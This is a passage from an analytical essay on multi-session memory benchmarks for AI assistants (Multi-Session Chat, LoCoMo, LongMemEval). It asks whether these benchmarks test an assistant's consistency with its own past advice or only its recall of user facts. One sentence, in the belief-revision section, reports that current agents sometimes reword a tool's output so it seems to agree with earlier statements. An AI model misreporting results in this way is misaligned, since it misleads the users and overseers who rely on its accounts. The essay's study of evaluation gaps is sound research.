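# Do multi-session dialogue benchmarks test an assistant's own consistency, or only its recall of user facts?

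## Recall, consistency and the parts of a memory test

A conversational assistant such as ChatGPT or Claude runs on a large language model, a program that writes by continuing the text it is given, called its context. A session is one continuous conversation. Each new session starts with an empty context, so by default the assistant has no access to what it told the user in earlier sessions. Developers address this by adding a memory, a store that carries text from earlier sessions into later ones. A language model with such a memory is called a memory-equipped assistant.

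Researchers compare these systems with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of past conversations and questions on which each system gets a score. Three of them, Multi-Session Chat, LoCoMo and LongMemEval, were designed to measure how well a system remembers earlier sessions. A good score may not show that the assistant itself will be consistent from one session to the next. An assistant could remember everything about its user and still contradict its own earlier advice, and it is unclear whether that would lower its score.

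### How text gets from one session to the next

The model's parameters, the numbers that training sets, do not change between sessions. Luo, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *From Storage to Experience*, a survey of memory for language-model agents, treat memory as a repository outside the model and write the system's behaviour as

a_t ~ π_θ(a_t | I, o_t, m_t), where m_t = Retrieve(M, o_t).

The assistant draws its next reply a_t from a probability distribution that depends on the parameters θ, the standing instructions I, the latest message o_t and the retrieved text m_t. M is the whole store, and m_t is the small part the software fetched for this reply. The parameters, instructions and store can all stay the same from March to April, but only the store holds anything from the March session. So when an assistant gives the same answer in both months, the store may be the cause, or training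 may have already made that answer likely.

*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) splits a memory system's work into indexing, retrieval and reading. Indexing turns a finished session into stored items, which may be whole exchanges, summaries or single facts ("the user is vegetarian"). Retrieval picks out the items most relevant to the new message. In the reading stage, the model receives those items in its context and writes a reply.

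Most systems also edit their stored memories over time. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (Du, 2026) describes software that summarises memories, removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and sometimes deletes entries. Repeated summarising loses details that come up rarely. In Du's example, a first-day instruction never to call the production database directly may survive one round of summarising but be gone by the third. A promise that an assistant made once, in passing, could be lost in the same way.

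### Consistency as a reason for having memory

Luo and colleagues call consistency over long horizons "the primary impetus for the early evolution of memory mechanisms". They divide it into consistency of state and consistency of goals. Memory is supposed to keep the system's state uniform, including its chain of reasoning, its picture of the outside world and its persona. Goal consistency matters because an agent that chooses each step on its local merits tends to lose track of the overall objective, and storing the goal explicitly helps correct this. Most of this concerns agents working through long tasks, and preventing a chatbot from contradicting its own opinions is only a small part of the motive. The failures listed in the survey are repeated exploration, accumulating errors and broken reasoning.

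*Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025), another survey, comes closer to that case. It separates coherence, which means recalling the history so that the conversation makes sense as a whole, from consistency, which it defines as "stable behavior and self-presentation over time". It says a system stays consistent, avoiding contradictions and arbitrary changes of stance, by recording facts about the user and "its own commitments". Yet its classification of stored facts by subject has headings for the user and the environment but none for the assistant, and it puts persona and past commitments under the user.

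Papers do not fully agree on why assistants need memory. *Learning to Remember* (2026) lists temporal consistency, along with user profiles and long-term preferences, among the things that memory supports in dialogue. Du instead gives five design objectives (utility, efficiency, adaptivity, faithfulness and governance). Faithfulness is the closest to consistency, but it covers only whether recalled information is accurate and current. Still, if consistency is one of the main purposes of memory, a memory benchmark that cannot detect inconsistency misses a good part of what developers hoped memory would provide.

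### What an assistant could be consistent about

A user fact is something true of the user that came up in an earlier session, such as a job, a pet or a preference. An assistant-side statement is something the assistant said. Many of these only give information, such as the name of a restaurant. Others commit the assistant to something, and only those matter for its consistency.

A self-description is what the assistant says about its own character, preferences, abilities or role, such as "I'm fairly blunt about first drafts." A stated view is a judgement or recommendation the assistant gives as its own, for example that a beginner should learn Python before Java. An undertaking is a promise or agreement to do something later, such as "From now on I'll give recipe quantities in grams."

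These categories can overlap. "I always use grams" is a self-description that a user could reasonably take as an undertaking. But each category needs a different test. A benchmark can test a self-description by asking the assistant about itself again, a stated view by asking for the judgement again, and an undertaking by giving the assistant a task where it applies, preferably without mentioning grams.

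### Remembering an answer and standing by it

Recall means correctly reporting what someone said in an earlier session. Cross-session consistency means giving compatible answers, or acting compatibly, in different sessions unless there is a reason to change. Suppose that in March a user asks which programming language to learn first, and the assistant recommends Python over Java. In April, with nothing changed, the user asks what it recommended last time and, separately, which language to start with. Each answer may or may not match the March recommendation, so there are four possible results.

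| | Recommends Python again | Recommends Java, for no new reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reports its March recommendation correctly | Recall and consistency | Recall without consistency |
| Cannot report its March recommendation | Consistency without recall | Neither |

A model can easily be consistent without recall. Jee and Shaw (2026), in *Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models*, asked eight models to choose between pairs of films, and as a check they put the same pair to the same model ten times. On average, between 96% and 100% of a model's answers matched its majority answer, and three of the models never varied in 400 calls. The models needed no memory of their earlier choices to do this. The setup allowed less variation than ordinary chat, because the models could answer only "A" or "B" and the experimenters set the temperature, which controls randomness in the output, to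 zero. Answers varied mostly on pairs of films that the model ranked close together, so one would expect a model's choices to change between sessions mainly when its preference is weak.

Baseline agreement is the rate at which two sessions without memory give the same answer. For user facts, the corresponding figure is how often a model without memory answers correctly. *Know It, Act on It* (Feng, Ma and Chersoni, 2026) put 1,000 questions such as "Do I have any seasonal allergies?" to four models with no conversation history, and every model scored below 3%. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because an open question is harder to guess than a choice between two films. Still, a correct answer about the user is good evidence that the memory worked, while a repeated opinion is hardly evidence at all. The assistant's promises are probably closer to user facts, at least when they are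 specific, because a model without memory is unlikely to switch to grams by luck for someone who cooks in cups.

Recall without consistency is the more troubling combination, and the closest measurements of it concern user facts. Feng and colleagues gave 16 systems two tests on each of 1,000 user preferences. One test asked for the preference directly. The other set a task that should have taken the preference into account but didn't mention it, such as planning a spring picnic for someone with a pollen allergy. Even the best system acted on only about two-thirds of the preferences it could report.

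*Keep It InMind* (2026) gives a starker example, in which a system reported the user's tree-nut allergy on request and then recommended macarons, which are made with ground almonds, even though the allergy was still in its memory store. Across the systems in that study, when a request called for a stored fact only indirectly, the fact reached the model's context in at most 12% of runs.

Fetching the right text does not always help, however. *We Are What We Remember* (2026), a study of long-running character dialogue, audits 100 failures. In 36 of them the stored item never reached the model, and in the other 64 it did, but the reply did not reflect it. *One Assistant, Many Memories* (2026) examines 497 memories that a system had to both report and use. Six memory systems recalled but did not use 21% to 27% of them, compared with 11% to 16% for models that had the full history in context.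 A better store would therefore remove only some of these failures.

Extending the point from allergies to the assistant's own advice requires a small inference. The model processes a stored line recording that it recommended Python like any other text. Retrieval might be easier than in the macaron case, since April's question closely resembles March's. But even if the line is retrieved, the model may give it no weight.

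### When a change of answer is not a fault

A useful assistant must be able to change its mind. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026) allow for this in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, where they propose that a system that asserts p at one time should keep p later unless new information changes the matter. They also list "persona and commitment consistency" as a separate measure from the accuracy of recall over time. Their paper is a proposal and contains no benchmark results. They score a single run through one task, so applying the criterion across sessions extends it, though they do suggest monitoring deployed systems for drift in commitments over weeks.

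The "unless" matters because new information can make an earlier recommendation wrong. If the user mentions in April that she has enrolled on a course taught in Java, the assistant should recommend Java instead of repeating "Python". Upreti and colleagues draw on Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson's theory of belief revision, in which new observations can force an agent to withdraw earlier conclusions. They also note that current agents sometimes fail to revise when they should, and instead reword a tool's output until it seems to agree with what came before.

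An assistant has good reason to change its answer when it learns new facts about the user, when the world changes, or when it discovers that the first answer was wrong. Random variation in the model's output is not a good reason. A user's displeasure is a harder case, because it is information about the user and usually not about the matter in dispute. The criterion is slightly different for promises, which the assistant should keep until it has fulfilled them, the user releases it, or circumstances make them impossible or harmful to fulfill.

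A tester also has to make sure that the question is the same in both sessions. Jee and Shaw found that four of their models ranked films in much the same order whether asked what they "prefer", what they "like" or what is "closer to your taste", with average rank correlations of 0.84 to 0.88. When the models were asked for a recommendation to a general audience, the correlation with those rankings fell to about 0.3. A model can therefore say it prefers one film in one session and recommend another to the public in a later session without contradicting itself.

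Counting changes is therefore not enough. *The Chameleon Nature of LLMs* (2025) tested three models with access to search on 1,180 conversations of 15 turns each, and the steadiest model changed its stance about 1.9 times per conversation. That is a lot for a single session, where nothing has to be carried over from an earlier one. But the count doesn't distinguish changes justified by a search result from changes with no cause. To tell them apart, a test has to control what the system learns between its first answer and its second.

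### Four parts and four questions

A memory test has a history, a memory store, a probe and a scoring rule. The history is the set of earlier sessions, and the store is whatever the system under test builds from them. The probe is the question or request that follows. The scoring rule grades the response against either a gold answer (the reference answer) or a description of what a good response would contain. A second language model, called a judge model, often does the grading. Wu and colleagues specify each test item as a list of dated sessions, a question, the date of the question, and an answer or rubric. The item doesn't include a store because each system has to build its own.

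Four questions about these parts show whether a benchmark could catch an assistant contradicting itself.

- Who speaks in the history? If it records two people chatting, there is no assistant in it whose statements could be contradicted. Wu and colleagues make this complaint about many of the benchmarks that came before theirs.
- Who wrote the assistant's lines? In a supplied history, people or other models wrote the past sessions in advance. The system under test never said those things, and agreeing with them shows that it can take over somebody else's statements. It does not show that the system would stand by its own.
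- Whose facts do the questions concern? Questions about the user's dog cannot reveal a change in the assistant's views.
- What earns credit? If the probe is "What did you recommend last time?" and the gold answer is "Python", an assistant can collect full marks and recommend Java in its next message.

The paired tests of Feng and colleagues go beyond recall, but all 1,000 target items are user preferences. The conversations are between a user and a chatbot, but GPT-5 wrote them and the systems under test ran on other models, so none of those systems had written the chatbot's words. One test gives credit for reporting the preference correctly, and the other for taking more account of it than the same model does without memory. A system could therefore reverse every recommendation in its history without losing points, provided that the new advice suited the user.

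## Multi-Session Chat and LoCoMo: conversations between two characters

Multi-Session Chat and LoCoMo both consist of conversations between two invented people over several sessions. Neither person is an assistant, but both describe themselves, hold opinions and make plans, so a model playing one of them could contradict what its character said earlier. Whether this would lower the model's score depends on the scoring method, which is quite different in the two datasets.

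### Several workers behind one character

Xu, Szlam and Weston (2021) released Multi-Session Chat in *Beyond Goldfish Memory*, when researchers mostly trained and tested chatbots on single conversations of 2 to 15 turns. Their baseline, Facebook's BlenderBot chatbot, could take in only 128 tokens (words or parts of words) of context, so earlier sessions did not fit.

Crowdworkers wrote the conversations by playing characters. Each character had a persona, a short list of sentences about its traits, experiences and opinions, drawn from a pool of 1,155 that other workers had written for an earlier dataset, PersonaChat. The first session is an existing PersonaChat conversation in which the two characters meet. For every later session, Xu and colleagues picked a random gap of one to seven hours or one to seven days and asked two workers to pretend that much time had passed and catch up. Training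 conversations have three or four sessions, while those for validation and testing have up to five, with about 66 utterances in all.

Different workers could play the same character from one session to the next, because crowdwork jobs are short and getting the same pair back would have been impractical. Someone playing a nurse with two dogs in session 3 might not have written the nurse's lines in session 2. To keep the characters consistent, other workers summarized the important points about each speaker from each session. The next pair used these summaries as their main reference and were instructed that anything new should make sense with the personal details already mentioned.

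Each new worker therefore started with no memory of the character's past and received a short text about it, roughly as an assistant with memory does. The comparison is limited because a worker who mentions the nurse's dogs in session 3 has been instructed to follow somebody else's notes, rather than returning to an opinion of their own.

### Scoring a model on a line that a person wrote

The main automatic score for Multi-Session Chat is perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text that already exists. The model receives the context and then the real next line, one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the tester records the probability of the token that the person actually wrote. For a line of N tokens w_1 … w_N that follows a context c,

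perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ ln p(w_i | c, w_1 … w_{i−1}) ).

Perplexity is one divided by the geometric mean of the N probabilities, so lower is better. A perplexity of 10 means the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a worker opened session 2 with "How is your dog", and the model gave the four words probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, the fourth root of that is 0.1, and the perplexity is 10. If adding a note to the context that the other character has a dog raises the probability of "dog" to 0.16, and the other three probabilities don't change, the product becomes 0.0016, the fourth root 0.2 and the perplexity 5. Better prediction of a single word that depends on memory can therefore halve the perplexity of a short line. Most words in ordinary chat don't depend on memory, so differences between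 models tend to be much smaller than this.

Xu and colleagues trained a 2.7-billion-parameter version of BlenderBot on the new conversations, varied what it received from earlier sessions, and used perplexity to find out which notes help. The perplexity differences are clearest for the first message of a session, since people tend to open by mentioning something they know about the other person.

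| What the model received from session 1 | Perplexity, opening of session 2 | Perplexity, all of session 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.96 | 9.46 |
| The full dialogue | 7.55 | 9.18 |
| Notes on both speakers | 6.98 | 9.04 |
| Notes on the partner only | 7.66 | 9.14 |
| Notes on the speaker only | 8.40 | 9.29 |

The "speaker" here is the character whose line the model has to predict. On openings, the notes on the partner alone produce about three-quarters of the full improvement in perplexity (2.30 points out of 2.98), and the notes on the speaker alone produce about half. The two sets of notes evidently overlap, perhaps because the characters talk about interests they share. But adding the notes on the speaker to those on the partner still lowers perplexity from 7.66 to 6.98.

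The 2021 text concludes the opposite, that keeping the "self summary is slightly more important". In its table, however, the notes on the partner give the lower perplexity in all four later sessions, both for openings and for all turns. Unless the row labels are swapped, the sentence is wrong. The table's ordering is also more natural, because a typical opening resembles the question about the dog, which belongs to the partner.

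This comparison is the closest that the automatic scoring comes to testing self-consistency. A model that has its character's history predicts the character's next line better than a model without it, so a system that ignored the history would score somewhat worse. But this shows little about contradiction, because the model writes nothing in this test, and perplexity depends only on the probability it assigns to the line a person wrote. Suppose that line is "I still eat meat", and after "I" the model assigns "still" and "never" a probability of 0.4 each. For "still", 0.4 is a very good result (the averages in the table correspond to probabilities of about 0.1 to 0.14), yet in a live conversation this model would start the opposite sentence just as often.

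### What the human raters counted

Xu and colleagues also had crowdworkers talk to the models, with the worker playing one character and the model playing the other. The conversation was meant to be the pair's fifth session, and a summary of the first four was available. For each of the model's replies, the worker marked whether it referred to the model's own character, referred to the worker's character, brought up a new topic, or was engaging. At the end, the worker gave the model an overall rating out of 5. Each conversation contained eight messages from the model, and workers rated about 650 to 670 replies per model.

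The memory systems in this experiment had two parts. One network summarised each new turn as a line to store, or classified the turn as containing nothing worth storing. A second network used the stored lines to write the reply. The store could hold facts about either character, so the design did not favour the partner.

| Model | Refers to own character's topics | Refers to partner's topics | Overall rating |
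|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot | 19.9% | 14.5% | 3.14 |
| Summary memory, RAG retrieval | 19.6% | 33.8% | 3.65 |
| Summary memory, FiD-RAG retrieval | 24.2% | 26.4% | 3.68 |

RAG and FiD-RAG both retrieve stored text and combine it with the conversation. With RAG, references to the partner's topics more than doubled, while references to the model's own character did not change. Xu and colleagues think the increase in references to the partner's topics is probably an important reason people found these models more engaging.

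Self-reference did rise with the memory-equipped FiD-RAG, from 19.9% to 24.2%. That model also received the highest overall rating, though by only 0.03. The difference in self-reference is a little under two standard errors if every reply is treated as independent, but replies from the same conversation are not. The rise may be real, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the jump in references to the partner.

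Workers had no box to tick for contradictions. If the model's character had two dogs in session 2 and the model wrote "I've never had a pet" in session 5, the worker could reasonably have ticked the box for a reference to the model's own topics. A worker irritated by the contradiction might have left the "engaging" box empty or given a lower rating at the end. Contradictions may therefore have lowered the model's scores, but we can't tell by how much from these figures.

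### Other datasets with two characters

Researchers still use Multi-Session Chat, often alongside two similar datasets. Conversation Chronicles contains about 200,000 episodes of five sessions each and varies both the time between sessions and the relationship between the speakers. GapChat leaves gaps of minutes to years between sessions and simulates events in the speakers' lives during those gaps, so someone about to start a course may have finished it by the next session. Ke, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Memory Learning for Long-Term Conversations*, tested a new memory system on 50 episodes from each of the three datasets. They describe all three as conversations between humans, but a language model wrote the dialogue in Conversation Chronicles.

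Most of their automatic scores compare the system's reply with the next line in the dataset. One of these, BLEU-4, counts the runs of up to four words that the two texts share. On Multi-Session Chat, with Google's Gemini 2.5 writing the replies, their system scored 1.13 out of 100, against 0.93 for Mem0, another memory system. The scores are this low mainly because a person could say many different things next in a friendly chat. Ke and colleagues note that a wide range of replies can be appropriate, which is why they also use a judge model.

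The judge model rates each system from 1 to 5 on five qualities, one of which is consistency. Consistency is defined to mean that the assistant "must avoid self-contradiction" and keep the same identity over days or weeks, so a system that contradicts itself in these two-character conversations should score lower. But the same definition also covers the system's knowledge of the user. A system that never forgets a fact about the user but keeps changing its own story could therefore get the same score as a system with the opposite problem. And if the earlier sessions are the originals from the dataset, the system didn't write them, so contradicting them is not the same as contradicting its own past replies.

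Ke and colleagues took their five qualities from earlier work on Conversation Chronicles and on DuLeMon, a Chinese dataset from 2022. The system built for DuLeMon stores persona facts about the user and the chatbot separately, so it has a place to record the chatbot's description of itself. This makes consistency easier to achieve, but a tester would still have to compare what the chatbot wrote in different sessions to find out whether it was consistent.

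### How two language models wrote LoCoMo

For LoCoMo, presented in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*, Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) used language models instead of role-playing workers to write the conversations, then had people correct them. The conversations are much longer than those in Multi-Session Chat. In the published version, they average about 600 turns and 16,000 tokens, over up to 32 sessions. In an earlier version, they average 300 turns and 9,000 tokens, over up to 35 sessions.

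According to their project page, Maharana and colleagues start with two software agents, each running on a language model and given a different persona. They then generate a timeline of events for each character, with links from causes to effects. For example, losing a job might lead to a move, and the move to a new hobby. The agents talk to each other session by session. Each has a memory module that retrieves relevant history, and each can send pictures and react to those it receives. Finally, human annotators edit the conversations so that they fit the timelines and stay consistent over the long range.

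Before annotators edited them, LoCoMo's dialogues were close to a good test of self-consistency. Two models with fixed personas and memories of earlier sessions wrote them, and every line was recorded. Someone could have counted how often an agent contradicted what it had said months earlier in the story, and whether retrieval had brought up the earlier statement when it happened. The annotators instead corrected the contradictions they found. This was sensible for a recall benchmark, since a question about where a character works has no single correct answer if she names two employers for the same month. But it also removed the evidence needed to measure self-consistency. Any contradictions that remain were made by the models that wrote the dialogue, not by the system being tested.

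In the question-answering task, the tested system reads a conversation between two friends, in which it took no part, and answers questions about them. Memory software for assistants usually assumes that the assistant is one of the speakers. *AMA* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each stored turn "user" or "assistant", and *LYCHEEMEMORY V2* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats a conversation as a series of user messages, each followed by the assistant's response. To run LoCoMo on such software, a tester has to either let one of the friends stand in for the assistant or adapt the labels. A friend who stands in for the assistant is still a person with a job and holidays, who shares news and does not give the sort of advice or promises that one expects from an assistant.

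This may be an advantage, because LoCoMo's questions concern both characters, and a memory system that stored facts about only one of them would do badly. Developers who tune their software on LoCoMo therefore have a reason to record both sides of a conversation, which benchmarks of user facts do not give them. Recording both sides helps a system recall the assistant's words, but as the macaron case showed, the system may still act against what it recalls.

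### Marking answers by the words they share

LoCoMo has three tasks. In event summarisation, a model has to reconstruct each character's timeline from the conversation, and the original timeline serves as the gold answer. In dialogue generation, the model continues the conversation. The third task, question answering, is the one that memory developers mostly report. Maharana and colleagues divide its questions into five types:

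- Single-hop questions, for which one session contains the answer.
- Multi-hop questions, which require combining several sessions.
- Temporal questions, about when things happened or in what order.
- Open-domain questions, which combine what a character said with general knowledge.
- Adversarial questions, which the conversation does not answer.

None of the three tasks includes a score for contradictions, although researchers had already built datasets for detecting them in dialogue. Such a score would have been of little use in event summarisation and question answering. Scoring the conversation history would mostly have measured the annotators' editing, and scoring the answers would have meant comparing short statements about other people. A contradiction score would have been more useful in dialogue generation, where the model writes as one of the characters.

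Maharana and colleagues score answers with token F1, which measures how many words an answer shares with the gold answer. Precision P is the share of the response's words that appear in the gold answer, recall R is the share of the gold answer's words that appear in the response, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). (Recall here is a technical term unrelated to memory.) Suppose the gold answer is "adopted two rescue dogs" and the response is "She adopted two dogs last spring". Three of the response's six words match, so P = 3/6. Three of the four gold words appear in the response, so R = 3/4, and F1 is 0.6. The response "adopted two rescue cats" names the wrong animal but scores higher, at 0.75, because three of its four words match three of the four gold words.

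Partly for this reason, newer papers add a judge model that assesses whether the answer is right in substance. The two scores can differ widely. When Huang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, the complete conversation, it scored 0.717 with the judge and 0.458 on F1. A judge model would presumably reject the cats answer. Like F1, however, it compares the response with a gold answer that reports what a character said or did. Neither measure checks whether the response conflicts with another answer from the same system.

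### LoCoMo scores in 2026

According to Maharana and colleagues, the best approaches in 2024 trailed people by 56% on question answering and by 73% on temporal questions. Retrieval worked particularly well when the store held assertions about each speaker's life and persona instead of raw dialogue. Scores have since risen considerably. Li and colleagues report 89.22% with GPT-4.1-Mini. Sheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory*, report 78.96% for TIDER, a system that estimates the dates a question refers to and then favors memories from around those dates. All these figures are for the original questions, not for LoCoMo-Plus, a later extension.

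The following results all use GPT-4o-mini to write the answers.

| System | Marked by a judge model | Token F1 | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete conversation in context | 71.7 | 45.8 | Huang and colleagues |
| Zep | 58.0 | 37.2 | Huang and colleagues |
| Zep | 41.6 | 26.9 | Sheng and colleagues |
| TiMem | 75.3 | 54.4 | Sheng and colleagues |
| TIDER | 79.0 | 51.7 | Sheng and colleagues |

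Zep, a commercial memory service, appears twice, and its two results differ by 16 points. On temporal questions alone, it scores 58% in one paper and 19% in the other. This is probably because the teams set up the service or marked the answers differently. Given gaps this large, a lead of three or four points over a figure from another paper means very little. The ranking of the systems also depends on the measure. TIDER scores higher than TiMem with the judge model but lower on F1.

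The first row is perhaps the biggest problem for LoCoMo as a test of memory. With the whole conversation in context and no memory store, GPT-4o-mini did better than it did with four of the memory systems in the comparison (Zep, LangMem, MemGPT and A-Mem). A 16,000-token conversation fits easily into the context of current models, so a high score may reflect careful reading of a long text, without any memory system.

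### Questions about the wrong speaker

Many of the adversarial questions attribute one character's actions to the other. Suppose Anna took up pottery after her divorce, and the question is "Why did Ben take up pottery?" The correct answer is that the conversation doesn't mention Ben taking it up. A system that searches its memory for pottery will find Anna's reason and may well give it as Ben's.

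An assistant can confuse what it said with what the user said. If a user says in March that Java is the better first language, and the assistant recommends Python, the assistant might wrongly remember in April that it recommended Java. It might then repeat the user's opinion as its own, or apologise for advice it never gave. An assistant can't stand by its own statements unless it keeps track of who said what, and the adversarial questions are the part of LoCoMo that tests this most directly. These questions were hard for the models of 2024. Maharana and colleagues found that models with long contexts struggled with them because they tended to make things up.

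Many recent papers leave out the adversarial questions, which make up 446 of the 1,986 in LoCoMo's released set. Sheng and colleagues use the other 1,540, and the only reason they give is that they are "following prior work". Li and colleagues also report only the four answerable types, and the overall figure in Huang and colleagues' table equals the average for those four types, weighted by number of questions. Sheng and colleagues also drop the unanswerable questions from LifeBench, a newer benchmark built on synthetic personal histories, and cite the LoCoMo protocol as precedent.

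Omitting the adversarial questions could change a system's score considerably. TIDER's 78.96% corresponds to about 1,216 correct answers out of 1,540. Its score on the full set would be 61% if it failed every adversarial question and 84% if it passed every one, and the published figure doesn't show where in that range it falls. The remaining questions also don't reward a system for declining to answer, because each has an answer in the conversation and wrong guesses aren't penalized.

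Putting them back would make LoCoMo a better test of attribution, but not of consistency. A system could work out that Anna took up pottery and Ben did not, but its own opinion of pottery would never come up.

### Does continuing the dialogue test a persona?

Maharana and colleagues make a larger claim for the dialogue-generation task. They argue that because the characters' later conversations grow out of earlier events, a model that continues them should have to keep the persona coherent and the story continuous. If a character broke her leg last week, she shouldn't be describing a ski trip today. This task comes closest in LoCoMo to testing whether a speaker stays consistent over time, and unlike question answering, it requires the model to write as one of the participants.

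The difficulty is in the scoring. The test model, MiniGPT-5, produces text and images, and the MM-Relevance score measures how similar its turn is to the turn in the dataset. The comparison uses embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or picture, so the wording need not match. But the dataset's turn is only one of many that would suit the character. Suppose that in the original, she sends a photo of a bowl and writes that she made it in her pottery class. If the model has her complain about physiotherapy instead, its turn may be consistent with the story and would still score poorly. A photo of a bowl with the message "I've never tried pottery, but look at this" would probably contradict three earlier sessions, yet it would score rather well because both turns are about pottery and show a bowl.

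A model that uses the character's history will presumably produce turns closer to the original on average, so the score should have some relation to coherence. But like perplexity in Multi-Session Chat, which also improved when the model had the speaker's own notes, the score rewards closeness to a particular line, and any penalty for a contradiction is incidental. The model is also playing an assigned character and continuing a history that other models wrote and people edited.

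The task could become a consistency test with fairly modest changes. The same model would have to play one character in every session, with its own replies added to the history, and the scorer would have to compare its later statements with its earlier ones instead of with a reference turn. This would lose the convenience of a fixed dataset, because each system would produce a different history that had to be scored separately. The test would also still concern an assigned character rather than the assistant itself. The LoCoMo results that Sheng, Li, Huang and their colleagues report are all for question answering.

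## LongMemEval: questions about the user and a few about the assistant's words

Wu and colleagues complained that no earlier benchmark, including LoCoMo, tested whether a system could recall information the assistant had provided or keep up with changes in the user's life. Their benchmark, LongMemEval, has 500 questions, each with its own history of chats between a user and an assistant. Some questions are about what the assistant said, so a system can lose marks for forgetting it, but it is much less clear that a system could lose marks for contradicting it.

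### One item from start to finish

Wu and colleagues began with a list of 164 user attributes in five groups: demographic information, lifestyle, situational context, life events and belongings. The attributes include occupation, bedtime, fishing and antiques. For "occupation", Meta's Llama 3 70B wrote a paragraph in the voice of a marketing specialist who averages 40 hours of work a week and up to 50 during peak campaign seasons.

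Language models then proposed questions with answers, about 1,000 for each question type. Most were poor, so the team kept about 5% and rewrote many of those by hand. The question in this case is "How many hours do I work in a typical week during peak campaign seasons?" and the answer is 50. The team split the answer into two evidence statements, one giving the 40-hour average and the other the ten extra hours in peak season, so a system needs both.

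Each evidence statement has its own session. Two copies of Llama 3 70B chatted for up to ten rounds, one as the user and one as the assistant. The copy playing the user was told to mention the fact only indirectly, so the user asks for help with a résumé and brings up the ten extra hours in passing. The copy playing the assistant got no special instructions. Human annotators then checked every session and edited roughly 70% of them, partly to make sure that the fact was there and sounded natural.

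LongMemEval then mixes these two sessions with unrelated ones. Half of the unrelated sessions are simulated chats about other attributes. A quarter come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations shared by ChatGPT users, and a quarter from UltraChat, a large set of machine-written dialogues. In the standard version, LongMemEval-S, each question has a history of about 115,000 tokens. *MoM* (2026) reports an average of 47.7 sessions per question, of which only 1.9 contain evidence. A longer version, LongMemEval-M, has about 500 sessions per question.

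The system under test receives the sessions one by one and builds its memory store. It then gets the question, which in this example comes on 20 May 2024, a little over two weeks after the second evidence session. GPT-4o, the judge model, reads the question, the gold answer and the system's response, and outputs "yes" if the response contains the correct answer and "no" otherwise. The score is the percentage of "yes" verdicts. When Wu and colleagues compared the judge with human experts on 30 questions of each type, it agreed with them on 98% of the answers GPT-4o had written and 97% of those from a small Llama model.

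### Seven types of question

The benchmark's documentation gives a count only for the abstention questions, and the paper gives the shares of the other types as rounded percentages, so the exact counts below come from results for two memory systems. *Eywa* (2026) counts each abstention question under the type that Wu and colleagues adapted it from, while *MutMem* (2026) counts abstention questions separately.

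| Type | Abstention included | Abstention separate | What a correct answer needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-session-user | 70 | 64 | A fact the user gave in one session |
| Single-session-assistant | 56 | 56 | Information the assistant gave in one session |
| Single-session-preference | 30 | 30 | Advice that fits something the user said |
| Multi-session | 133 | 121 | User facts combined from two or more sessions |
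| Knowledge-update | 78 | 72 | The latest value of a user fact that changed |
| Temporal-reasoning | 133 | 127 | Dates or order of events in the user's life |
| Abstention | – | 30 | Recognising that the user never gave the information |
| Total | 500 | 500 | |

Fifty-six of the questions (11.2%) are about what the assistant said. A system that got all of them wrong could still score 88.8%, slightly more than the 88.2% that *Eywa* reports for its system on the whole set.

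### What the assistant questions ask for

In an example from Wu and colleagues, the user asks which of several restaurants in Rome would be best for a romantic dinner. The assistant recommends Roscioli, praising its "cozy and intimate atmosphere". The test question, in a later session, is "Can you remind me of the romantic restaurant in Rome you recommended for dinner?" The gold answer is "Roscioli".

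The user had asked for the assistant's judgement, so the assistant's original message expressed a view. But the test question is only about what the assistant said, so anyone who can find the right line in the transcript can answer it, even if they have never thought about restaurants.

Other questions of this type don't involve an opinion. Vectorize, which makes the memory system Hindsight, publishes its results item by item. In one item, the user returns to a conversation about the fusion breakthrough at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and asks who the article named as the President's chief adviser for science and technology. The answer is Arati Prabhakar. Her appointment was public knowledge, so a model might answer correctly from its training data without any memory of the conversation.

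Neither question is about how the assistant described itself or what it promised to do. The data files label this type "assistant_previnfo", presumably short for previous information, which is a fair description. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* (2026) likewise defines the task as recalling "an assistant-provided fact". *RecMem* (2026) describes it as "ensuring consistency in the agent's own history", which seems too generous. To pass, a system must report the record accurately, which is useful to a user who has forgotten the name of a restaurant, but it doesn't have to agree with anything in the record.

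### Full marks for advice the system would reverse

Suppose an assistant has the Rome session in its memory store. The user asks for the reminder, the assistant replies "I recommended Roscioli", and the judge model marks the answer correct. In another session, with the same store and no new information, the user asks where to take his wife for a romantic dinner in Rome. The assistant advises against Roscioli, calling it cramped and noisy, and suggests somewhere else. It has contradicted its earlier recommendation and the reason for it, but its score is still perfect because LongMemEval contains only the first question.

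The reversal wouldn't necessarily lower the score even if it came in the graded answer. The judge's instructions for this question type are to accept a response that contains the correct answer and reject one that contains only part of it. They don't mention anything else in the response. "I recommended Roscioli, but it's a poor choice for a romantic dinner" contains the correct answer, so a judge that followed its instructions would presumably accept it.

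Conversely, an assistant without memory that picks Roscioli every time would get no credit, because it couldn't report having recommended it.

The 30 preference questions come closest to asking for fresh advice. In the printed example, the user has asked about flashes for a Sony camera, cleaning a Sony lens and finding a more comfortable camera bag. The test question asks for accessories that would complement the user's photography setup, so the system has to recommend something itself. However, the gold answer describes what the user would want (accessories compatible with Sony equipment), and the judge is told to accept a response that "recalls and utilizes the user's personal information correctly". As in the tests by Feng and colleagues, the system could reverse the assistant's earlier advice without losing credit if the new advice suited the user.

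Better questions could close these gaps. One could add "Which restaurant would you recommend now?" to the Rome item and check whether the answer is still Roscioli. There is also a problem that rewording the questions would not solve.

### Whose words are in the history

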